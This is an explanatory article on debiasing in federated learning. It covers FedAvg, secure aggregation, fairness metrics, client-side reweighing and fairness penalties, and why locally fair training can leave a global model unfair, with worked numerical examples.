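# Client-side and server-side debiasing in federated learning, and its practical limits

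## Federated learning, group bias and how bias is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed model, and a server combines the copies into one global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where the useful data are private messages and pictures. The method also suits institutions such as banks. A bank with branches in several countries may not be legally allowed to move customer records across borders, but it can still train one loan model on the records of all its branches.

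A model trained this way can treat demographic groups unequally, for example by refusing creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Developers who hold all the data can count such errors by group and correct for them. In federated learning nobody holds all the data, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) pointed out that many deployments also lack any record of sensitive attributes such as sex or race.

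Client-side debiasing methods change the local training, by giving some samples more weight or by penalising unfair predictions. Server-side methods change how the server combines the clients' models, or adjust the global model itself. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Server Steps In* that many earlier methods of both kinds depend on one particular way of averaging models, and that many serve only one measure of fairness.

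### One training round

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client then runs gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of records, works out how the prediction error changes with each model parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After one or more passes over its data, the client returns the new parameters. The server averages what comes back:

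$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of samples, and $n$ is the total across participating clients. Suppose two hospitals with 900 and 100 patients return the values 0.2 and 1.0 for some parameter. The new global value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. The server sends out the result and the next round begins.

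The weights $n_k/n$ make every record count equally, whoever holds it, when they are used to average errors. If $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on client $k$'s data, then $\sum_k (n_k/n) F_k(w)$ is its average error over all records. But FedAvg averages parameters, and the average of two good neural networks can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. Their average performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but beat both when they started from the same ones. FedAvg gives all clients a common starting point in every round, which helps to explain why it works in practice.

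Model updates can reveal private data even when the raw data stays on users' devices. In some simple text models, the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words a user has typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, therefore designed a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' values. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 20, 30 and 40, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. The random numbers are 15 for the first and second clients, 50 for the first and third, and 70 for the second and third. The clients then send 20 + 15 + 50 = 85, 30 − 15 + 70 = 85, and 40 − 50 − 70 = −80, which wraps round to 20. The messages add up to 190, which wraps round to 90, the true sum. The individual messages look random,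 and here the first two clients send the same number although their values differ.

If a client drops out partway, its random numbers don't cancel and the sum is wrong. Clients therefore give each other encrypted fragments of their secrets beforehand, so that enough of the remaining clients can together remove the uncancelled numbers. A second layer of masking stops the server from falsely declaring a client absent in order to unmask its update. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. For FedAvg, each client multiplies its update by $n_k$ before masking, and the server divides the summed updates by the summed sample counts. Secure aggregation still reveals the sum and anything that can be inferred from it, but it rules out any server-side step that needs to inspect a single client's update.

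### How bias gets in

In *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (2020), Abay, Zhou and colleagues list four sources of bias. They start with those that can occur in any training set, namely labels that record past prejudice or too few examples of some group. In federated training, each client passes on its own version of these biases through its updates. Clients' data also differ. For example, a bank branch near a women's college has mostly female customers, so neither its gender balance nor its lending history resembles the whole bank's.

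*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) notes that because FedAvg weights clients by $n_k$, a biased model from a client with more data has more influence on the average. In the hospital example above, if the larger hospital underdiagnoses women, its model gets nine tenths of the weight, and good practice at the smaller hospital can do little to offset the bias.

Some clients hardly take part at all. Phones usually join only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and McMahan and colleagues noted that speakers of American and British English will plug in at different times, but left the problem outside their study. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, examined a published trace of 1,000 devices and found that 213 were available less than 5% of the time, and over 60% less than half the time. They also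 emulated ten clients training an image classifier. Whole groups of image classes disappeared at once when clients that tend to be offline together failed together, whereas the missing classes varied from run to run when clients failed independently. Average accuracy barely reflected this loss, but only because the test skipped any class that no active client covered.

*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) illustrates the effect with a two-client example in which the model is a single number. One client's data favour 0, the other's favour 100, and the best compromise is 50. The first client is reachable in nine rounds out of ten and the second in one out of ten, independently, and the server averages over the clients it reaches. The expected result settles at about 6, even though nothing is wrong with either client's data or training.

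Counting only the clients that sometimes drop out understates the problem, because some people never enrol. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) separates enrolment, which depends on things like device type, software version and consent, from participation in a given round. If a population has equal numbers of new and old phones, and owners of new phones enrol with probability 0.8 and owners of old phones with probability 0.2, four fifths of the enrolled phones are new, even if every enrolled phone participates in every round. Morishita divides each update by the client's estimated probability of being both enrolled and participating. Correcting for participation alone leaves an error that more training does not remove. Correcting for both recovered the intended objective in simulations with synthetic data, but in a real deployment it requires information about people who never enrolled,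 which is usually hard to get.

The averaging itself may also add bias. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) trained models on US census data with 51 clients, one for each state plus Puerto Rico, each holding 1,000 training records. All clients took part in every round, so client selection could not have affected the results. For income prediction, they measured the difference in error rates between men and women (the equalized odds gap, defined below) on each client's own test data. The gap averaged 0.146 when clients trained alone, 0.177 when their data was pooled, and 0.198 under FedAvg. Accuracy rose from 73.8% when clients trained alone to 78.5% under FedAvg.

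The increase from 0.177 to 0.198 is weak evidence, since the pooled result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.030. The difference was clearer on a task using celebrity photographs, where the gap was 0.222 pooled and 0.264 federated. On two other census tasks, predicting health coverage and employment, joining the federation lowered the gap. Chang and Shokri's observations of individual clients in the income task are more informative. Local training at the least biased client reduced the gap, and the averaging step then undid the reduction. At the most biased client, local training increased the gap and averaging reduced it. Joining therefore helped clients whose own gaps were large and harmed those whose gaps were small.

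### Fairness metrics

Most metrics start from a count of right and wrong decisions for each group. Suppose a lender has scored 100 men and 100 women, and we know which of them would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 28 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 15 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 35 | 54 |

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for someone who would repay, and $A$ for the sensitive attribute, here sex.

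The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$, the rate of positive predictions. The lender approves 55% of men and 34% of women, a gap of 0.21. This metric does not account for who would repay. A perfect predictor would approve only the 50 men and 40 women who would repay, and the gap would still be 0.10.

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A, Y=1)$. Among people who would repay, the lender approves 40 of 50 men (80%) and 28 of 40 women (70%), a gap of 0.10. Using this measure assumes that only people who would repay are wronged when denied a loan.

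The equalized odds gap is the larger of two differences between groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A, Y=0)$. Among those who would default, the lender approves 15 of 50 men (30%) and 6 of 60 women (10%). This difference of 0.20 exceeds the 0.10 difference in true positive rates, so the equalized odds gap is 0.20. The equal opportunity gap does not include the difference in false positive rates.

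The predictive parity gap conditions on the prediction instead of the true outcome. It compares $P(Y=1 \mid A, \hat{Y}=1)$, the share of positive predictions that are correct, between groups. Of the 55 approved men, 40 repay (73%), and of the 34 approved women, 28 repay (82%), a gap of about 0.10. Yu and colleagues call a version of this measure "calibration". They compare each group with all groups combined, rather than with the other group, and take the largest difference. Overall, 68 of the 89 approved applicants repay (76%), so their figure here would be 0.06. Calibration normally means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, which their formula does not test because it uses only the yes-or-no prediction.

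With more than two groups, papers usually report the largest difference between any pair. Some papers keep the sign, and in FairFed a negative value means that the disadvantaged group does worse. Abbreviations can mislead anyone comparing results, because "EOD" stands for equal opportunity difference in FairFed but for equalized odds in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025). Readers can learn very little from a table headed only "fairness", because a model can improve on one of these metrics while getting worse on another.

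Consistency measures whether similar people get similar predictions, without dividing them into groups. For each person, one takes the absolute difference between their prediction and the average prediction among their nearest neighbours in the data, then averages these differences over everybody. If the model refuses an applicant but approves four of her five nearest neighbours, she contributes |0 − 0.8| = 0.8. In the form that Yu and colleagues use, lower is better. The measure depends on how similarity is defined, and a lender that refused everyone would get a perfect score. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that clients may hold data on people with quite different features, which makes similarity across clients hard to measure.

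### Fairness for whom, and on whose data

"Fairness" in federated learning research often has nothing to do with sex or race. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) annotated 121 papers and found four main meanings: similar model performance across clients, fairness between demographic groups, rewards in proportion to each client's contribution, and a fair chance to take part in training. Salazar and colleagues collected 231 works with "federated" and a fairness-related word in the title, of which only 48 dealt specifically with demographic groups.

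The debiasing methods discussed here aim at group fairness, which is most easily confused with equal performance across clients. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call the latter client fairness in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at each of two banks. All its errors at both banks could still fall on creditworthy women, and a method that evens out accuracy across banks would not correct this. Accuracy could also be 95% at one bank and 80% at the other, with men and women faring equally well within each. The same method could then narrow the gap between the banks, but there would be no gap between men and women within either bank to correct.

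The size of a fairness gap between groups depends on the data used to measure it. Global fairness is measured on all clients' data combined, and local fairness on one client's data. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives loan examples where one holds without the other. For example, if one bank has 90 women and 10 men as applicants and another has 10 women and 90 men, a model could refuse everyone at the first and approve everyone at the second. Each bank would treat men and women identically, so both local demographic parity gaps would be zero. Across the two banks, however, the model would approve 10% of women and 90% of men, a global gap of 0.8.

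A model can also be fair globally but unfair at every client. Suppose two banks of the same size each have equal numbers of men and women, and the model approves all the men and no women at one bank, and all the women and no men at the other. Overall approval rates are equal, so the global gap is zero, even though each bank discriminates as severely as possible. When every client's data follow the same distribution, global and local fairness coincide. Otherwise they can differ greatly, and models that are fair on each client's own data can combine into a global model that is unfair.

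Averaging the local gaps therefore does not give the global gap. The server needs totals across all clients: how many women the model approved, how many women there were, and the same for men. Secure aggregation can provide these totals without exposing any single bank's figures. Local gaps can also be undefined or unreliable. A client with no creditworthy women in its data has no equal opportunity gap, and a phone with one user has no gap between men and women on any measure. When a group has only a handful of people, the gap can be calculated but is mostly noise, which is why Chang and Shokri gave each client 2,000 test records.

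### Three questions for sorting the methods

Salazar and colleagues sort debiasing methods by whether the debiasing happens on the clients, on the server, or on both, and find that most methods use both. The labels that papers give their own methods are less reliable. It is easier to compare methods by asking which side computes the correction, which side applies it, and what the client sends besides the ordinary model update.

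Ezzeldin and colleagues describe FairFed as server-side because it changes the weights in the average, but much of the method runs on the clients. Each client first debiases its own training by a method of its choice. In every round, it also tests the global model on its own data and contributes fairness and accuracy figures through secure aggregation. The server, which mostly just adds up these contributions, sends back the global figures, and each client uses them to calculate how much its own update should count. A client that runs only plain FedAvg software could not take part because it would not perform these extra steps.

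The answers for five methods, which later sections explain properly, look like this:

| Method | Who computes the correction | Who applies it | What else leaves the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reweighing | Each client, from its own data | Each client, in training | Nothing |
| Global reweighing | The server, from all clients' counts | Each client, in training | Noisy counts for each combination of group and label |
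| FairFed | Clients and server together | Clients debias and scale their updates; the server sums them | Fairness and accuracy figures, under secure aggregation |
| EquFL | The server, from synthetic data | The server | Nothing |
| Client post-processing | Each client, after training ends | Each client, on its own predictions | Nothing |

The two reweighing methods come from Abay and colleagues and differ only in whose data determine the sample weights. Yu and colleagues proposed EquFL, in which the server builds an artificial dataset from early versions of the global model and uses it to compute one extra update per round. The last row describes *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, in which clients train with plain FedAvg and each then adjusts the finished model's outputs to suit its own fairness requirement.

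Of the five, only EquFL leaves the clients' routine unchanged. Other server-side methods need a validation set at the server to evaluate the clients' models. Salazar and colleagues suggest that clients could contribute samples to this set in proportion to the groups they hold, but then raw records would leave the client, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

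## Debiasing on each client alone: sample weights and fairness penalties

The simplest way to debias a federated model is for each client to apply a fairness method to its own data while it trains. The server and the rest of the FedAvg round stay the same. This is usually called locally fair training. Researchers developed all the methods below for data held in one place, but a client can use them because its local training is ordinary training on a smaller dataset.

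A client has to use the sensitive attribute to debias its training, because deleting the attribute is not enough. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) trained a standard logistic regression classifier on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.189 with sex as an input and 0.184 without it. Other features, such as marital status or occupation, carry much of the same information.

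### Reweighing the samples

Suppose a client holds 100 training records, 40 from group 0 and 60 from group 1. Ten records in group 0 and 40 in group 1 have a positive label, such as a repaid loan. The positive rates are 25% and 67%, so a model that fits these records well will tend to favour group 1.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, correct this by giving each record a weight. They first work out how common each combination of group $s$ and label $y$ would be if the two were independent, which is $P(s)P(y)$. They then divide by how common the combination actually is:

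$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

Half of the client's records are positive, so the weights are:

| Group and label | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, positive | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Group 0, negative | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group 1, positive | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |
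| Group 1, negative | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted positive rate of 50%. Reweighing equalizes the groups' positive rates in any dataset that contains all four combinations of group and label. Of $n$ records, $nP(s,y)$ have group $s$ and label $y$, and multiplying by the weight gives $nP(s)P(y)$. Positive records therefore make up the same weighted fraction, $P(y=1)$, of every group. The weighted totals are still 40 for group 0 and 60 for group 1, so reweighing shifts influence between the positive and negative records within each group but does not give a small group more influence overall.

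During training, the client multiplies the loss on each record by the record's weight. Missing a positive case in group 0 then adds 2.0 / 0.75 ≈ 2.7 times as much to the loss as missing one in group 1. Some learning algorithms cannot handle weights, and for those Kamiran and Calders resample the data instead. The client in the example would draw 20 records, with repeats, from the ten positive records in group 0, then 20 from the 30 negative ones, and so on down the last column. In a variant called preferential sampling, they duplicate or drop the records closest to the boundary between a positive and a negative decision, on the theory that past discrimination mostly affected borderline cases.

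Reweighting is unreliable when a combination of group and label is rare. If each group had 50 people, with one positive in group 0 and 25 in group 1, the single positive record in group 0 would get a weight of 13, and the model would depend heavily on anything unusual about that person. If group 0 had no positive records, there would be none to upweight.

Balanced training data also do not guarantee balanced predictions. Kamiran and Calders argue only that a model trained on such data is likely to discriminate less, as measured by the demographic parity gap. Reweighing can widen other gaps. In *FairBatch*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that reweighing pooled Adult data cut the demographic parity gap from 0.125 to 0.052 but raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.054 to 0.134. (They compare each group with the whole population, so their figures are smaller than differences between groups.)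 On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, reweighing lowered the demographic parity gap from 0.192 to 0.103 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.239 to 0.137.

Abay and colleagues call the federated version local reweighing. Each client computes these weights once, from its own records, before training starts, and there is nothing to tune.

### Penalising unfair predictions

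The second approach changes the training loss. Kamishima and colleagues add a fairness penalty, which they call a prejudice remover, to the loss of a logistic regression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\, R(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction loss and the last term is a standard guard against overfitting. $R$ is the penalty, and the client chooses $\eta$ to set how much fairness counts against accuracy. The penalty is

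$$R(\theta) = \sum_{i}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} M(y \mid x_i, s_i)\,\ln\frac{\hat{P}(y \mid s_i)}{\hat{P}(y)}$$

where $M(y \mid x_i, s_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to outcome $y$ for person $i$, $\hat{P}(y \mid s)$ is the average of these probabilities within group $s$, and $\hat{P}(y)$ is the average over everyone. Divided by the number of records, $R$ is the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, a standard measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. If every group has the same average prediction, each logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the penalty vanishes.

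Suppose the client's model in the last example predicts average probabilities that match the labels, 0.25 in group 0 and 0.67 in group 1. The penalty per record is then 0.086. It falls to 0.013 if training narrows the averages to 0.40 and 0.57, and to zero if both reach 0.50. The penalty is a surrogate for the demographic parity gap, which depends on yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions flip abruptly as the parameters change, so they give gradient descent no direction to follow. The penalty instead uses predicted probabilities, which change smoothly.

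Kamishima and colleagues tried several values of $\eta$ on 16,281 Adult records, with sex as the sensitive attribute:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.851 | 0.189 |
| η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
| η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
| η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |

The model in the last row is close to useless, even though it appears fair and loses only a moderate amount of accuracy. Only about 24% of people in this dataset have a high income, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate and have no gap.

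The method has two other drawbacks. Kamishima and colleagues fit a separate set of parameters for each group, so the model needs a person's sex to make a prediction, whereas reweighing needs the attribute only during training. The penalty also makes the loss surface uneven, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. In a test on artificial data, results became unstable once $\eta$ exceeded 200.

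### Why the penalty is hard to tune across clients

Abay and colleagues adapted the prejudice remover to federated learning by having every client train with it locally. They consider having to choose $\eta$ its major disadvantage, because clients differ in how much data they have and in whom the data describes, and because each client's local model affects the global model only indirectly.

Under this formula, the penalty depends on each client's mix of groups, so one value of $\eta$ may not suit every client. Suppose a second client's model makes the same average predictions, 0.25 for group 0 and 0.67 for group 1, but only one person in 100 at this client belongs to group 0. The penalty per record falls to 0.0036, about a twenty-fourth of its value at the first client, even though the model treats the two groups just as unequally. A value of $\eta$ that works at the first client will do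 almost nothing at the second, and a value large enough for the second could severely reduce accuracy at the first. Clients could each set their own $\eta$, but they could only judge the combination after the server had averaged the results, and testing each new combination would take another full round of federated training.

The values Abay and colleagues chose vary widely, so a value that suits one dataset or attribute is a poor guide for another. On Adult they used 1.25 for sex and 11.5 for race, while on COMPAS they used 1.5 for sex and 0.75 for race.

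Newer penalties also seem to work less well when clients are small. In *pFedFair* (2025), each client applied a different penalty using only its own data. The experiments divided Adult among 20 or 50 clients, with groups split 20:80 or 80:20. Moving from 20 to 50 clients widened the demographic parity gap in seven of eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight. The changes were mostly small. In one typical case, the gap rose from 0.040 to 0.049 and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.3%. A likely reason is that each client has fewer people from whom to estimate the difference between groups.

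### The first federated tests

Abay and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of the two approaches in 2020. They trained logistic regression models on Adult and COMPAS, keeping only a few features such as age, education and, for COMPAS, the number of prior offences. They split the Adult training data among eight clients with 4,884 records each and the COMPAS data among five clients with 1,154 each, so that all clients in a federation had similar data. They held out a fifth of each dataset as a common test set.

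They measured fairness in four ways: the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap, the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, and the ratio of the groups' positive rates. The ratio proved too erratic to rely on. They took the acceptable range for each measure from AI Fairness 360, an IBM software toolkit.

On Adult, local reweighing brought all four measures into the acceptable range for both sex and race, with little change in accuracy. On COMPAS, it did so for most of the measures. The fairness penalty reduced bias on three of the four measures on Adult and half on COMPAS, but not enough to reach the acceptable range. A higher $\eta$ sharply lowered the F1 score, a measure of how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms. However, the penalty's results varied less from run to run than those of reweighing.

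Ezzeldin and colleagues later repeated part of this test with 20 random seeds instead of three runs. When five clients had nearly identical data, local reweighing changed the equal opportunity gap between women and men on Adult from −0.180 to 0.014 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On COMPAS, where they compared white and non-white defendants, the gap barely changed, from −0.078 to −0.077. The benefit on Adult therefore looks reliable, but on COMPAS it seems to depend on the details of the test.

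Abay and colleagues also ran experiments in which all clients trained but only some reweighed their data. Bias in the global model dropped substantially even when only two of the eight Adult clients, or one of the five COMPAS clients, did so. They concluded that local reweighing does not need every client's cooperation, which would be useful in practice because a server cannot easily make clients follow a preprocessing step.

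This finding deserves caution. Two clients out of eight supply only a quarter of the average, so one would expect a partial improvement, and the clients had similar data, so a correction learned at one suited the rest. The results were also noisy: across the federated experiments, the three steadier measures had standard deviations of about 0.2, as large as the original gap between men and women in the Adult data. Ezzeldin and colleagues varied the share of clients that used reweighing, under their own aggregation rule, and found that fairness deteriorated markedly as that share fell.

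### Clients that hold only one group

Local methods fail completely when each client's data come from a single group, as they might at a women's clinic or on a phone with one user. If everybody at a client belongs to group $s$, then $P(s) = 1$ and $P(s,y) = P(y)$, so

$$W(s,y) = \frac{1 \times P(y)}{P(y)} = 1$$

When a client's records all come from one group, every record gets a weight of 1, and the client trains exactly as it would without debiasing. The prejudice remover fails for the same reason. The group average $\hat{P}(y \mid s)$ equals the overall average $\hat{P}(y)$, so the penalty is zero whatever the model predicts and whatever the value of $\eta$.

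Abay and colleagues tested this with two clients that each held 3,735 Adult records. At first, one client's data were 85% male and the other's 85% female. They then raised the imbalance to 99% and finally to 100%, where local reweighing had little or no effect. Ezzeldin and colleagues likewise found that local reweighing performed about as well as plain FedAvg with two all-female and three all-male clients.

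At 99%, however, local reweighing still brought most measures into the acceptable range, even though each client had only about 37 people from its smaller group. This is surprising, because the weights do little to balance the data as a whole. Roughly 30% of men and 11% of women in Adult have high incomes. Reweighing raises the women's weighted rate to about 30% at the mostly male client and lowers the men's to about 11% at the mostly female client. Because nearly all the men are at the first client and nearly all the women are at the second, the gap between men and women in the pooled weighted data would still be about 0.18, compared with 0.19 originally.

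One possible explanation is that FedAvg averages parameters rather than records. After reweighing, neither client's data show any link between sex and income, so each local model can learn that sex makes no difference. If both models ignore sex, their average will too. The clients differ only in how common high incomes are overall, and averaging puts the global model somewhere in between. This mechanism fails in the 100% test, where the mostly male client becomes entirely male and its model cannot learn anything about the effect of sex.

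If that explanation is right, the result depends on very few people. Of 37 women drawn at random from Adult, only about four would have high incomes, and a sample with a different four could produce a different model. Three runs are not enough to show how often the method would work with so little data.

Abay and colleagues also tried less extreme imbalances, with five clients whose smaller group made up between 10% and 50% of the data. Local reweighing remained effective whether each client had 2,000 records or the clients had between 500 and 2,000.

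Another option is to add synthetic data for groups missing from a client's records. In *AFed* (2025), each client does this and then trains with a penalty for violating demographic parity, on the grounds that debiasing with local data alone will fail on the global distribution. The synthetic samples let the client compare groups even when its real records come mostly or entirely from one group, but the result depends on how realistic those samples are.

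### FairBatch and fair linear representations

Two other methods are often used as local baselines in federated experiments. One is FairBatch, by Roh and colleagues, which changes how often each kind of record appears in the training batches without changing the loss. After each pass over the data, it compares the model's error rates between groups and draws more records from the group with the higher error rate.

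Equal opportunity compares the groups only on people with a positive label. Let $\lambda$ be the share of each batch that goes to positive records from group 0. In the example client, positive records make up half the data, so positive records from group 1 get a share of $0.5 - \lambda$. Initially $\lambda = 0.10$, the natural share. If the model misses a larger share of positive cases in group 0 than in group 1, the client raises $\lambda$ by a small fixed step, say 0.01. Otherwise it lowers $\lambda$ by the same amount. In a batch of 200, one step up would raise group 0's positive records from 20 to 22 and lower group 1's from 80 to 78, leaving the 100 negative records unchanged. The client keeps adjusting $\lambda$ until the two error rates are about equal.

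Because the shares respond to the model's errors, FairBatch avoids a weakness of reweighing, whose weights stay fixed throughout training. On pooled Adult data, where reweighing more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, FairBatch reduced it from 0.054 to 0.011 with little change in accuracy. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.239 to 0.022. A version for demographic parity cut the demographic parity gap on Adult from 0.125 to 0.010, though accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.3%. Programmers can adopt FairBatch by changing one line of code, but they have to choose a fairness metric in advance. The proof that $\lambda$ approaches its best value applies only when there is a single share to adjust, and demographic parity and equalized odds require two.

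Fair linear representations change the features instead. He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, remove from each feature the part that correlates with the sensitive attribute. If $x$ is a column of values for one feature and $p$ is the column for the sensitive attribute, both shifted to have a mean of zero, the new feature is

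$$r = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p$$

With two groups, this amounts to subtracting the group's average from each person's value. Suppose two people in group 0 have incomes of 20 and 40 (in thousands), and two in group 1 have 40 and 60. The group averages are 30 and 50, so the new values are −10 and 10 in both groups. A person's income now counts only relative to others in the same group. Another setting allows partial removal, for users who want to give up less accuracy.

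The method takes under 200 milliseconds on Adult and works with many kinds of model, but it removes only linear correlation. Two groups with the same average income can still differ in how widely incomes are spread, and a flexible model could use that difference. He and colleagues prove that predictions will be uncorrelated with the sensitive attribute only for linear regression. In a federation, if each client subtracts its own group averages, the same income can also turn into different values at different clients, even though they are training one shared model.

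Neither method helps a client whose data contains only one group. FairBatch needs error rates from at least two groups to compare, and the fairness penalty has no correlation to remove when the sensitive attribute never varies.

### Why clients might still prefer to work alone

Purely local methods are easy to add to an existing federation. With local reweighing or the prejudice remover, clients send only the usual update, so they never have to tell the server how many women or Black customers they have or how well the model performs on them. The server can still use secure aggregation or a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or the coordinate-wise median. When a client joins late or drops out, the other clients don't have to recalculate their sample weights.

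Each client can also choose the method that suits its data, since the best method varies by dataset. When Ezzeldin and colleagues gave clients nearly identical data, so that the researchers' own aggregation rule made little difference, reweighing reduced the demographic parity gap on Adult from 0.177 to 0.108, while fair linear representations increased it slightly to 0.185. On COMPAS, fair linear representations worked better, reducing the gap from 0.149 to 0.019, while reweighing reduced it only to 0.135. The researchers also let some clients use reweighing and others FairBatch in the same federation, and the global model was still fairer than one trained without debiasing.

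Client-side debiasing requires every participating client to know its users' sensitive attributes and run modified training software. Yu and colleagues count the software requirement among the main limitations of this approach. It matters less to a dozen banks that have agreed on a common system than to the operator of an app on millions of phones, many of which run old versions.

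## Why locally fair training can leave the global model unfair

Suppose two banks share one loan model. Bank 1 has 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and the model accepts 80% of each group. Bank 2 has 20 applicants from group A and 80 from group B, and the model accepts 20% of each group. The demographic parity gap is zero at each bank. Across the two banks, however, the model accepts 64 + 4 = 68 of the 100 applicants from group A and 16 + 16 = 32 of the 100 from group B, so the global gap is 0.36.

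A single model can produce this result without taking the applicant's bank as an input, for example if client 1's applicants have much higher incomes. The local methods described so far would not correct the result. If the training labels follow the same pattern, local reweighing gives every record a weight of 1, and the prejudice remover's penalty on these predictions is zero.

More generally, suppose the model accepts the same share $r_k$ of both groups at client $k$. The global gap is then

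$$\Big|\sum_k \big[P(k \mid A) - P(k \mid B)\big]\, r_k\Big|$$

where $P(k \mid A)$ is the fraction of group A that belongs to client $k$. In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.8 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.36. The gap is sure to vanish if both groups are spread across the clients in the same proportions, or if every client has the same acceptance rate.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, give a similar example in which two college departments each accept men and women at equal rates, but the college as a whole accepts 26% of women and 74% of men. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a dataset can disappear or reverse in the whole. Wang and colleagues prove that the global gap can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when every local gap is zero.

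### The best that each approach can achieve

*Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (Zeng, Chen and Lee, 2021) compares three ways of training a fair model on data divided among clients. In the simplest, an ensemble, each client trains a locally fair model once, and the final model averages the predictions of these local models. The second is locally fair training with FedAvg, in which clients average their parameters every round. The third is centralised fair training on pooled data.

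Their theory uses a simplified setting in which all clients have the same amount of data and the only feature is a number $x$, such as a credit score. The probability of a positive label rises with $x$ in the same way for everyone, but the distribution of $x$ can differ across groups and clients. A model $f$ may use both $x$ and the person's group. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

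Write $D_i(f)$ for a model's demographic parity gap at client $i$, and $D(f)$ for its global gap. For the ensemble, each client finds the most accurate model for its own data that keeps its own gap below a chosen limit $\varepsilon_i$:

$$\min_f\; P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid \text{client } i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_i(f) \le \varepsilon_i$$

Locally fair training with FedAvg looks for a single model that is accurate over everybody's data and meets every client's limit:

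$$\min_f\; P(\hat{Y} \neq Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_i(f) \le \varepsilon_i \;\text{ for every client } i$$

Centralised fair training has only one limit, on the global gap:

$$\min_f\; P(\hat{Y} \neq Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(f) \le \varepsilon$$

The ensemble's weakness is that it applies each client's model to everyone, although the client made that model fair only on its own data. Zeng and colleagues give an example with two clients, each half group A and half group B. At client 1, scores average 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 70. At client 2, scores average 3 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model accepts anyone with a score above 0.

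At client 1, this rule accepts half of each group, so client 1 keeps it. Client 2 needs different cutoffs to be fair. With a cutoff of 2 for group A and −2 for group B, it accepts 84% of each group. But when client 1's model is applied to client 2's applicants, it accepts 99.9% of group A and 16% of group B, a gap of 0.84. Averaging the two models halves the gap at client 2 to 0.42. Both models have almost no gap at client 1, so the global gap is about 0.21. Stricter limits cannot lower it, because each model is already fair on its own client's data.

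A single shared model that used client 2's cutoffs everywhere would do much better, with no gap at client 2 and a gap of about 0.02 at client 1.

Zeng and colleagues prove that locally fair training with FedAvg can reduce the global gap to zero when all clients have the same group shares. The global difference in acceptance rates is then the average of the local differences, so it is zero if they are all zero. They also prove that the ensemble cannot reach zero under two further conditions: ordinary training favours different groups at different clients, and the ensemble still favours the group that ordinary training favours overall, however strict the clients' limits are.

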